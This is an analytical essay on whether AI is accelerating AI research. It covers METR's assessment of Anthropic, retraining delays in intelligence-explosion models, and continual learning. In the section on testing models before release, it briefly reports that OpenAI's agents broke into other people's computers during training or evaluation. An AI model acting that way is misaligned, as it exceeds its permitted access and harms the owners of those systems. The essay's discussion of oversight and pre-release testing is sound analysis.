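Most of what outsiders know about the best models inside laboratories comes from the companies themselves. The main exception is METR's investigation at Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR examined whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of any speed-up came from AI. METR published its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on 5 November.

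METR's work took over eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what it could see, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training computation in different areas, measures of algorithmic efficiency, headcount, and about 15 interviews with important staff. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive.

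METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, meaning those that a program or a language model can grade, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The best public support is the 1.9x estimate from Anthropic's index, but METR also drew on evidence it couldn't publish. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3x or 3x. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the METR team wasn't unanimous.

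METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the acceleration is the extra 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7. On this simple split, Anthropic would still be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, so AI would be multiplying its progress by roughly 1.6 (1.9 ÷ 1.2).

The evidence for the 80% is much less direct than the evidence for the speed-up. METR was confident that Anthropic hadn't started increasing its training computation faster, which removes one alternative explanation. One researcher described how AI might have helped, telling METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas. Staff also estimated, by emoji votes on Slack, that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, but METR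 gave these votes little weight. Someone who sets up experiments 12 times as fast may still have to wait for the computers, or find that most of the experiments lead nowhere.

Some of the researchers interviewed named causes other than AI. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers quoted in the report mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another researcher favored an explanation unrelated to AI, but Anthropic had removed the words that identified it. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share grew afterwards.

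Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information. METR had submitted about 100 pages, and says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the removal leaves outsiders trusting METR on the questions where its evidence was open to several readings. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, which is a modest reason to trust it.

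### A step at Mythos or a faster trend

The released models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos. The unreleased ones matter because a jump and a lasting acceleration are hard to tell apart at first. Suppose Anthropic's index had been rising by 15 points a year. If Mythos Preview added 5.8 points once and growth then continued at 15 points a year, the best models would be 5.8 points above the old trend line in both April and October 2026. If growth instead rose to 29 points a year in October 2025, they would be 7 points above the line in April 2026 and 14 points above it in October.

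The two explanations differ by about one point in April and by eight in October. The most recent models are therefore the most useful for telling them apart, and in October several of those models existed only inside Anthropic. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had used fewer of these models and estimated an acceleration of 1.7x, Infobae reports. Adding the newer models raised the estimate to 1.9x and made a single step a poor explanation.

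A step is still possible. dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits quite well. If the faster growth starts ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to benefit from it, the factor is 1.69. On this reading, Anthropic made one unusually large advance and then used the resulting model to speed up its research.

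This mixed account is plausible, and it would put the current acceleration below METR's main estimate. METR's finding about training computation may count against it, since an unusually large training run would be the most obvious cause of a jump. But dprkay points out that the finding may mean only that computation hasn't started to double faster. A company whose computation is growing steadily could still use an unusually large share of it on one model.

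### Objections to the estimate

Brinsa explains that the confidence interval for the 1.9x estimate, 1.5 to 2.8, reflects the uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. The estimate also ranges from 1.1x, an acceleration that would hardly be noticeable, to 2.9x under different assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. METR says that most of these alternatives fit about equally well.

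Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for why the figure is lower, at 1.4x, when all developers' models are included. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If the older scores were too low, part of the acceleration never happened. Anthropic's index may also measure something different. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thinks it probably contains more programming and agent tasks than Epoch's, and recent models have improved most in these areas.

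*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, on LessWrong, offers an explanation that doesn't depend on AI speeding up research. The 2024 acceleration in the ECI record was a speed-up at OpenAI. Anthropic's models didn't accelerate until late 2025, when they too began to improve about twice as fast. If AI research assistants had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the industry should by now be improving at about four times its original rate, and it isn't. Anthropic may just have learned to do large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI.

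METR's finding about computation doesn't refute this objection, because a laboratory can get more from reinforcement learning without increasing its total computation any faster. The objection also fits METR's view that factors other than AI were important in late 2025. It is less convincing for October 2026, when METR thinks AI accounted for most of the acceleration. METR reached that conclusion after seeing Anthropic's internal data on reinforcement learning, but readers can't check whether the data justify it, so nostalgebraist's explanation remains a serious alternative.

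Benchmark scores may also fail to capture the work that matters. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts based on the METR time horizon with OpenAI's data on how its staff use AI. The length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those forecasts implied. The data concern another company, so they don't contradict METR's estimate for Anthropic, but they are a good reason not to read "twice as fast on well-specified tasks" as "twice as fast at research". Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR gives the same warning about messier tasks.

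These objections cast more doubt on the size of METR's estimate than on its direction. Anthropic's models have probably improved faster since late 2025 on the kinds of tasks in benchmarks. The evidence for a full doubling is weaker, and the evidence that AI caused 80% of the change is weaker still.

### Fitting trends to release dates

A constant release lag is fairly harmless to a forecaster. If every model comes out four months late, the public curve has the same slope as the internal one and is simply four months behind. The trouble starts when the lag changes. Let $I(t)$ be the internal frontier, rising by $g$ points a year, and let $L(t)$ be the lag in years. The public frontier is then $P(t)=I(t-L(t))$, and its slope is

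$$P'(t)=g\,\bigl(1-L'(t)\bigr).$$

Suppose the lag shrinks from seven months to one month over three years, or by two months a year. If the best internal model improves by 15 points a year, the best model on sale then improves by 17.5. This distortion is larger than the one calculated earlier for more frequent releases, but still much too small to explain the doubling of the ECI's growth in 2024.

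The opposite error may matter more now. If safety concerns lengthen the lag from one month to four over a single year, internal growth of 29 points a year will look like about 22 to the public. A forecaster could mistake the growing lag for a slowdown in AI progress. Once the lag stopped growing, the public frontier would again advance at the full 29 points a year, which would look like an acceleration.

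Forecasters can avoid some of this by dating models from when they came into use inside the company. Brinsa reports that for models Anthropic never released, METR used the day on which most employees got access. But forecasters have to use the same kind of date for every model. Suppose they used launch dates for released models and staff-access dates for unreleased ones. If staff typically got access two months before launch, the unreleased models would appear almost five points too high, at a trend of 29 points a year. That error alone could make progress seem to accelerate.

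Outsiders also learn about changes late. METR dates the acceleration to October 2025, but many forecasters revised their expectations only after its report of November 2026. Mowshowitz argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that they should have done so months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying. Waiting for an outside check was understandable, since companies have commercial reasons to describe their progress as fast, but it left forecasters with outdated expectations for much of the year in which the change took place.

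### Testing models before anyone can buy them

Many safety tests take place because a company wants to release a model. That makes sense for dangers that come from customers, such as misuse, but a model can cause other harm before release. It can break into someone else's computers during training or evaluation, as OpenAI's agents did, or speed up the development of its successor.

Anthropic's early warning threshold for research speed-ups shows how public disclosure can lag behind a company's models. In August 2026, the company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and included a true figure above 2 as a plausible possibility. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated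 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. The public learned of this on 5 November, almost four months after the July date.

Testing only at release would also miss any model that never comes out. OpenAI found the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra through its own tests, so internal testing can work. But a rule that required outside testing only before a sale would not have applied once OpenAI shelved the model. It would be better to require testing when staff first get access. Regular tests of the best internal model would also help, because a model can improve a lot between milestones. At 29 points a year, the best model would gain about seven points between quarterly tests, more than the gap between Mythos Preview and the old trend.

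Outside evaluators would need access to the models themselves, but METR worked from records and interviews in its investigation. It neither requested nor received permission to try Anthropic's unreleased models.

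## Whether retraining time limits progress once AI does AI research

METR thinks AI caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration. If AI keeps taking over more of the work, it might eventually do all of a lab's research, and each better system would then find the next improvements faster. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems, but these systems can't yet design and build their own successor, and it isn't inevitable that they will.

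One objection to the fastest forecasts is that a better training method does not improve an AI's abilities until someone trains a model with it. Suppose AI systems doing research take a week to find a method that makes training twice as efficient. If a training run takes three months, they will work at their old level until it ends, because they still have their old weights. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates that training a new frontier model takes about three months. Even so, it says delays are shorter in software than in chip production.

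Tom Davidson, who also worked on the 2023 estimates of compute-equivalent gains, examined the objection in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he calls a rough research note. A software intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves AI software faster and faster, without needing more chips. Software here means every source of progress except computation, including algorithms and data. It doubles, roughly, when a laboratory can get the same ability from half as much computation.

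### One doubling spent on speed

Davidson first leaves out retraining and asks how many times software must double before the pace of progress doubles. The smaller this number, $N$, the faster progress accelerates. His rough estimate is 5, but he thinks it could be as low as 2 or higher than 10.

He then adds a training run after each round of research. To complete the whole cycle twice as fast, the laboratory has to halve both the research time and the training time. Five software doublings halve the research time. A sixth halves the training time on the same chips, if the laboratory uses it to train an equally good model with half the computation rather than a better model with the same computation. The pace therefore doubles after six software doublings instead of five.

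Retraining always costs one doubling, so it matters most when $N$ is small. Going from 5 to 6 is an increase of 20%, while going from 1 to 2 is an increase of 100%. The effect on the calendar follows from a short calculation. If the first doubling takes a time $\tau$, each later one takes $2^{-1/N}$ times as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings take

$$\tau\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}2^{-k/N}=\frac{\tau}{1-2^{-1/N}}.$$

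The table assumes that the first doubling takes one month, with or without retraining.

| Doublings before the pace doubles | Time for a thousandfold gain (10 doublings) | Time to "infinity" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (moderate case, no retraining) | 5.8 months | 7.7 months |
| 6 (moderate case, retraining) | 6.3 months | 9.2 months |
| 1 (extreme case, no retraining) | 2.0 months | 2.0 months |
| 2 (extreme case, retraining) | 3.3 months | 3.4 months |

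Retraining delays a thousandfold gain by only about two weeks in the moderate case and by nearly six weeks in the extreme case, where the gain takes 66% longer than it would without retraining.

The date of "infinity" in the last column is useful for comparing two versions of a model, but it isn't a forecast that AI will become infinitely capable. It only marks a point by which the model's assumptions must have broken down. The sum is finite only because each doubling is shorter than the last, and the formula sets no minimum length. With $N=1$, the tenth doubling would take 1.4 hours and the twentieth about five seconds, which is too little time to run an experiment, let alone train a model. Davidson points out that real progress would hit some other limit first.

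### The spreadsheet model

Davidson also built two spreadsheets, which gave a much larger delay. They model a laboratory that has just used a 100-day run of $10^{29}$ operations to train an AI that can fully automate AI research. The laboratory gets no new chips. With retraining, it uses half the computing power from that run to look for better algorithms and half to keep training the AI. Without retraining, it uses all the computing power for research, and each discovery improves the AI immediately.

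The version with retraining starts slowly. After 60 days, better algorithms make each new training operation worth four of the original ones. But the AI's total effective training has grown only 1.6-fold, because so much of it still comes from the original run. The AI's productivity rises in step with that total, so research speeds up only after the new training begins to outweigh the old. Davidson warns that the details are rough, and he gives conflicting figures for the total after 200 days, with 13 times its starting value in his table and 100 times in his text.

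The results below are the number of months until software reaches infinity. Davidson didn't report a 30-day result for $N=2$.

| $N$ | No retraining | Retraining, 100-day initial run | Retraining, 30-day initial run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | – |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining roughly triples the time a software intelligence explosion takes if the initial training run lasts 100 days, and roughly doubles it if the run lasts 30. Davidson concludes that the explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training runs get shorter before it begins or labs find large improvements that don't require retraining.

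### Why the two methods disagree

For $N=3$, the spreadsheet starts with a software doubling time of 1.2 months. With that value, the earlier formula gives 5.8 months without retraining, close to the spreadsheet's five. With retraining, $N$ becomes 4 and the formula gives 7.5 months, less than half of the spreadsheet's 16. The two methods therefore differ mainly in how much time they add for retraining.

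Davidson attributes the difference to their assumptions about what happened beforehand. In the simple argument, laboratories have been shortening their training runs as research sped up, so a three-month run has shrunk to about nine days by the time software progress is ten times as fast as in 2025. In the spreadsheet, progress is already that fast but training still takes 100 days, as if full automation had arrived overnight.

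The gradual story has fit the record better so far, since AI's contribution at Anthropic seems to have grown over many months. But it also requires laboratories to shorten their runs, and nine days may be shorter than they would want. The earlier rule puts the best length of a run at $1/g$, or about 50 days if software doubles every 35 days and the number of chips is fixed. On that rule, the delay would probably fall between Davidson's two answers.

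The delay also depends on how the spreadsheet divides chips between training and research. Davidson says the laboratory does only half as much research when it has to retrain. That alone would double the time to infinity for $N=3$ from five months to ten, which is the whole delay in the 30-day case. If so, the laboratory loses time there mainly because training takes chips away from research, and hardly at all because it has to wait for a run. But Davidson also gives both versions the same initial doubling time of 35 days, which doesn't fit with halving the research, so it is unclear how much of the delay comes from sharing chips.

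A real laboratory might not need to give up half its chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Most of the rest went to experiments. A laboratory that kept this split would lose little research to retraining, but each run would take longer than if it used every chip.

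### What could make the wait shorter or longer

Davidson notes that research can continue during a training run, whereas the simple argument assumes that research and training happen one after the other. Even so, a discovery made halfway through a run may have to wait for the next run.

This problem doesn't arise in the spreadsheet, where the laboratory keeps training the same AI and new methods take effect as soon as it finds them. That isn't always possible, since a change of design like Olmo Hybrid's requires a new pretraining run. The researcher Ege Erdil made a version of Davidson's model in which each new AI is trained from scratch. Davidson links to it but doesn't discuss its results.

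Starting from scratch is a bigger handicap at the beginning of an intelligence explosion than later on. Suppose software has become four times as efficient since a laboratory trained its current AI in a 100-day run. Another 100 days on the same chips would add four times the original amount of effective training. The laboratory would end up with five times the original amount if it continued from the old weights, and four times if it started again. If software were 100 times as efficient, the totals would be 101 and 100, so discarding the old weights would make almost no difference. A model trained from scratch would take 25 days to catch up with the old one after a fourfold efficiency gain, but only one day after a hundredfold gain.

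Training may also be hard to shorten. A run is a long series of updates to the model's weights, each of which depends on the one before. A million updates at five seconds each take 58 days. A better method might need much less arithmetic per update, but the chips would still have to exchange their results. If that took half a second per update, the run would take at least about six days unless it could use fewer updates. Davidson acknowledges that retraining could slow an explosion much more if laboratories can't spread the work over enough chips.

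Reinforcement learning adds another delay, because a model has to finish an attempt before it can learn from the result. If the task is to run a one-day experiment, 100 rounds of attempts and updates take 100 days, however many copies of the model work in parallel. Developers can overlap the rounds by training the model on attempts made by a slightly older version of it, but as models take on longer tasks, this delay may come to limit progress more than pretraining does.

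Some improvements need no training run, such as better prompts, better tools, and ways to run the same weights with less compute. Davidson's version without retraining describes these reasonably well. If a laboratory finds out how to run twice as many copies of its AI on the same chips, it can have twice as many AI researchers almost immediately. Davidson left such gains out of the version with retraining, so his 16 months could be too long. The size of any overestimate depends on whether these gains run out, as harness improvements tend to once a system has what it needs.

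### What the shorter cycles of 2026 change

In March 2025, Davidson estimated that frontier models came out one to two years apart and that a training run took about three months, so research seemed to take longer than training. From August 2025 to September 2026, a new model set the ECI record every seven weeks on average.

If research had become the shorter step, retraining would limit progress more. Suppose a laboratory spends 12 months on research and then three on training. If AI makes the research ten times as fast and training still takes three months, the cycle falls from 15 months to 4.2, so progress is 3.6 times as fast. But if research takes one month to begin with, the cycle falls from four months to 3.1, and progress is only 1.3 times as fast.

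The seven weeks, though, are an average across several companies, each with overlapping cycles, so they don't measure the length of one cycle. Many releases repeat only the post-training. Olmo 3.1, for example, took just three more weeks of post-training. A discovery that improves post-training might therefore reach a finished model within weeks, which is close to Davidson's 30-day case.

A discovery that requires new pretraining probably takes much longer to put into use. November's flagships were released five to six months after their knowledge cutoffs, which gives no sign that the whole process now takes seven weeks. Whether retraining would hold back automated research therefore depends partly on what kind of improvements the AI finds. A laboratory could make quick progress for a while by improving post-training, then slow down when it needed a better base model.

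### A ceiling instead of infinity

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, capped software efficiency instead of letting it grow to infinity. They simulated what would happen after a company acquired AI that could replace each of its researchers with 30 equally able ones thinking 30 times as fast. The amount of computation stays fixed, and progress slows as software approaches the cap, which is between a million and $10^{16}$ times its starting efficiency.

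They estimated about a 60% chance that such AI would compress at least three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress at least ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent rate, from software and computation combined. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

Adding retraining, by replacing $N$ with $N+1$, hardly changed the results. The probability of at least three years of progress in one went from 56% to 57%, and the probability of at least ten years went from 17% to 19%. Part of the reason is that fast acceleration is rare in their model. Each doubling takes $2^{p(1/r-1)}$ times as long as the one before, where $r$ is the return to research and $p$ reflects how well many researchers can work in parallel. When $r$ is above 1, progress accelerates, and

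$$N=\frac{1}{p\,(1-1/r)}.$$

With their median values, $r=1.2$ and $p=0.3$, this gives $N=20$, so retraining raises $N$ only to 21. Even the most favourable values they considered, $r=3.6$ and $p=0.6$, give $N=2.3$. Their simulations therefore never include the extreme case of $N=1$, where retraining would matter most. The simulations also start with a median $N$ much higher than the 5 in Davidson's earlier note, although the paper still gives 5 as its rough median.

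Retraining slightly raised the probabilities. This may be because Davidson and Houlden assume that laboratories can let their training runs get longer again when progress slows, which softens the slowdown. The changes are small enough that random variation between simulations could also explain them.

The rerun tests only how training time affects later acceleration, because Davidson and Houlden had already allowed for training time in their estimate of the initial speed-up (2x to 32x). They also assume that nobody pauses to understand the new systems or check that they are safe. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 make that assumption look doubtful, and a safety check that took a fixed number of weeks would have much the same effect as a training run that couldn't be shortened.

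Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives more weight to such fixed delays. It calls the physical duration of the feedback loop the generation time, and argues that accelerating growth would probably end once developers could no longer reduce it, which makes a rise to infinity somewhat less likely. By the earlier rule for run length, software improves about 2.7-fold during a run of the best length, so a thousandfold gain takes about seven generations. If no generation can take less than two weeks, that gain takes at least 14 weeks. Growth would still be very fast, but if each generation brought the same proportional improvement, it would be exponential and would never reach infinity.

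### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Retraining time matters much less if AI's contribution to research is too weak to keep progress accelerating. Cunningham and eight other economists studied what they call a self-sustaining acceleration, which would continue even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computation stopped growing.

Their test follows the feedback loop once round. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if

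$$a\cdot b\cdot c>1.$$

Here $a$ is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, $b$ is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point, and $c$ is the number of ECI points gained when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so $a$ is about 1. They put $c$ at about 6.5. For the product $abc$ to exceed 1, each ECI point must add at least 15% to research effort.

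They have no direct measurement of $b$, so they made a rough estimate from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Since $4^{1/16}\approx1.09$, that is a productivity gain of about 9% per ECI point, well below 15%.

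If algorithms became twice as efficient, for example, the ECI would rise by about 4.5 points. A self-sustaining loop would then need research effort to double, but at 9% per point, research effort would rise by only about 48%.

The 9% may be too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because a company's research depends on experiments as well as engineers. If productivity in fact doubled, each point added only 4.4%. But 9% is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising, so the most recent points may have added more than the earlier ones.

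The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues took their figure for algorithmic progress, 3x a year, from a 2024 estimate for pretraining, but they also list a newer estimate of 10x a year for all stages of training. Switching to 10x alone would more than double $a$ and lower the threshold to about 7%, so the same 9% would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. But research effort has probably been growing faster too, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation helps show what laboratories need to measure, but it is much too sensitive to these estimates to settle whether they have crossed the threshold.

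In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Some direct evidence suggests that AI agents doing research run out of useful ideas. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors kept making progress, at an estimated cost of about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. This is only one task, and better agents may get further before running out of ideas, but the result suggests that running more agents for longer won't automatically sustain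 progress.

Another of their concerns is that recent algorithmic advances seem to help large training runs more than small ones. This matters for retraining because Davidson's argument depends on a laboratory being able to use a better algorithm to train an equally good model with half as much computation. If the algorithm helps only at large scale, the laboratory may not be able to use it to shorten the run, and retraining would slow progress by more than one doubling. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because laboratories kept making their runs larger. If computation stopped growing, or short runs became valuable, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, which could ease the problem.

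The need for new data could also lengthen the cycle. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that AI above human level would have to produce its own high-quality data, because people couldn't supply it. The essay predicts that this would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it, since reinforcement learning can already produce data better than any from humans. But a laboratory that had to make new data before each training run would wait longer between generations, even if the run got shorter.

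A loop that can't sustain itself can still speed up progress considerably. With the estimates above, $a\cdot b\cdot c$ is about 0.56, which means each increase in the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency leads to another 0.56 times as large. Total growth is therefore $1+0.56+0.56^2+\dots$, or about 2.3, times what other inputs would produce alone. So the estimate derived earlier from METR's figures, that AI multiplies Anthropic's progress by about 1.6, is compatible with a loop below the threshold.

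Retraining time affects how quickly that happens. If each term in the sum requires a new model, reaching about 90% of the total takes three generations after the first. That would take nine months if each generation took three months, and three months if each took one month.

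## What learning on the job would do to the pace

A model that could learn from its own work wouldn't have to wait for the next training run to improve. In his essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, argues that the lack of this ability is one of the main things holding AI back. He had spent over a hundred hours building small tools to tidy transcripts and pick out clips, and he rated the models' work 5 out of 10. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked. A model could pick up his style partway through an essay, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended.

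Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone to a line of students, each of whom plays once, then leaves notes for the next. However good the notes get, no student will play well on the first attempt. He therefore thought that if AI progress stopped in 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person does. He expected its value to rise suddenly once it could, because copies doing different jobs could combine what they learned. Such a model might become superintelligent without better algorithms.

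Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel about the bottleneck, according to Transformer. He told Patel in November 2025 that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Sutskever expects companies to deploy future systems as learners that pick up a job by doing it, rather than as finished products that already know every job. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, founded the company Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn this way. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is far too complex for any agent or simulator to capture, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations.

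### The prediction for 2026

Anthropic's leaders were more optimistic about how soon this would happen. In August 2025, Dario Amodei said there was some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026.

With less than a month of 2026 left, Douglas's prediction looks wrong. On 2 December, Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) still described the models that companies use as unable to learn continuously, so that staff have to guide them repeatedly, like new employees. No frontier laboratory appears to have announced a model that can. "Satisfying" is vague, so someone could count better notes, longer context windows and Cursor's five-hour cycle, but none of these gives an ordinary customer an assistant that improves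 over six months as a good employee would.

Patel's own forecast was more modest. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he expected laboratories to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning and that would be real progress, but he thought human-level learning would take another five to ten years. Even the early form he expected in 2026 has barely appeared outside Cursor.

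Amodei gave no date, so his claim is harder to check, though sixteen months without a product are slight evidence against it. Another explanation, offered as a guess in Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?*, is that laboratories could already ship such models and only safety concerns are stopping them. That seems to overestimate the technology, given how little the small models described earlier learned when researchers tried to correct their facts.

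### The case for doing without it

Many people in the field think continual learning is unnecessary. In June 2026, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* set out their argument before answering it. A model needs far more training examples than a person would, but a lab pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. After training, what matters is how well the model learns within a session, which has been improving. If a new employee takes six months to become useful, perhaps a context window could hold all six months of experience.

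In six months, or about 1,000 working hours, an agent that reads and writes 10,000 tokens an hour, a low estimate, would go through 10 million tokens. The largest context windows in common use hold one or two million, so fitting six months of work into one is an ambitious goal but not an absurd one.

Patel replies that Amodei told him a model trained on short contexts may get worse when a company serves it with long ones, which suggests that skill on short tasks doesn't automatically carry over to long ones. The stored context also grows with every lesson and every user. People compress what they learn, which Patel thinks helps them apply it elsewhere, whereas a context window keeps the original detail. He adds that 30% to 50% of a lab's computation goes to serving users, and the model currently learns nothing from it.

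The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on Patel's first essay, thought AI was usually limited by something other than its inability to learn on the job. In June 2025, AI still couldn't match what a human programmer did in three hours, which is too short for learning on the job to make much difference. Zvi, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, was also less pessimistic than Patel, and thought better instructions and tools would have solved Patel's problem with writing style. Later results support Greenblatt on programming. By February 2026, a model with fixed weights had the longest measured time horizon, about 12 hours. But METR's tasks include all the information an agent needs, so these results are weak evidence about jobs that depend on months of experience with one company.

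Frequent retraining could also provide much of the benefit. Suppose a laboratory retrains every three months on what its users did, and each new version takes two months to reach them. By the earlier formula for the shortfall, $L+D/2$, the model on sale is on average 3.5 months behind its users' experience. Daily updates would remove nearly all of that delay, a one-time gain of about four points at 15 ECI points a year. Continual learning would bring much more only if it captured lessons that periodic retraining misses.

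### The overhang argument

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* gives a reason to expect faster progress. An overhang is a stock of unused ability that becomes available quickly when someone supplies a missing part. The essay points out that models already have two excellent memories, weights that hold more facts than anyone could learn in several lifetimes and context windows that hold hundreds of pages. But nothing passes from the context to the weights. If a method like Google's Titans or Hope could connect them at full scale, models might improve suddenly, much as they did when labs scaled up reinforcement learning.

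Learning on the job would probably help most with long tasks. When the essay appeared, METR allowed up to 8 million tokens per task, while Claude Opus 4.5's window held 200,000. An agent that used its full allowance would fill the window 40 times, and its harness would have to summarise or drop material each time. A model that stored the important parts in its weights could avoid much of that loss. But an agent with a million-token window would fill it only eight times, so longer contexts have already used up some of the overhang.

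A commenter on the essay doubts that the right design is enough for a model to learn on the job. Models learn to use long contexts from books, documents and snippets joined together, and hardly any of this text shows someone failing at a task, getting feedback and gradually improving. The objection is serious because a model may need many such examples before it learns how to learn, and they would be expensive to collect.

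### Two hundred working years a week

The case for very fast gains depends on copies of a model pooling what they learn. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies, each for 40 hours a week. Together they work 400,000 hours a week, which would take a person working 2,000 hours a year about 200 years. If each copy could learn from all of that work, the model would soon have more experience than any human expert.

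Much of that experience would be repetitive, though. If a situation comes up at random once every $T$ hours, the chance of meeting it at least once in $H$ hours is $1-e^{-H/T}$. The table assumes that all the copies do the same kind of job.

| How often the situation comes up | Chance that one person meets it in a year | Chance that the pool meets it in a week |
|---|---|---|
| Once a week | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
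| Once a year | 63% | nearly 100% |
| Once in a 40-year career | 2.5% | 99% |
| Once in 2,000 working years | 0.05% | 10% |

The other 9,999 copies add little for everyday work but help with rare cases, and how much that matters depends on the job. Patel doubts that the millionth AI consultant would see much that the others had missed. A reader replied on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that many jobs have a long list of rare problems, and that an AI may need to handle them to replace a worker rather than just help one.

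Some experience also takes a fixed amount of time to gain. After one week, the pool will have done 200 years of work without finishing any project that takes two months. Running more copies provides more examples of whether a business strategy worked, but every copy still has to wait for the outcome. Another commenter noted that nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars to learn how to win a war.

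### Combining what the copies learn

If each copy updates its own weights, someone has to combine the results. According to *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, an essay about how AI agents might change companies, averaging several fine-tuned models often keeps a large part of what each one gained. The essay describes a possible cycle in which copies separate, learn, merge and separate again. Patel (2026), in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, expects merging to be harder than updating one user's weights, but thinks researchers will eventually solve it.

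Simple averaging works best for lessons that many copies learn, which are the lessons where pooling helps least. Suppose one of 10,000 copies meets a rare problem and changes a weight by 1 to handle it, while the others leave that weight alone. The average changes by only 0.0001, so the lesson is almost lost. Adding the changes together would keep it, but then a change that every copy made would count 10,000 times.

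A company can avoid this by pooling the data and training one model on all of it, as Cursor does. At 10,000 tokens an hour, 400,000 hours produce 4 billion tokens, which is manageable for a company that already collects billions every five-hour cycle. Getting permission to pool the data is the greater obstacle. *Coasean economics of agent swarms* predicts that security and privacy concerns will prevent firms from sharing what their agents learn. If the 10,000 copies are split equally among 100 firms, each firm can pool the experience of only 100 copies, which amounts to two working years a week instead of 200.

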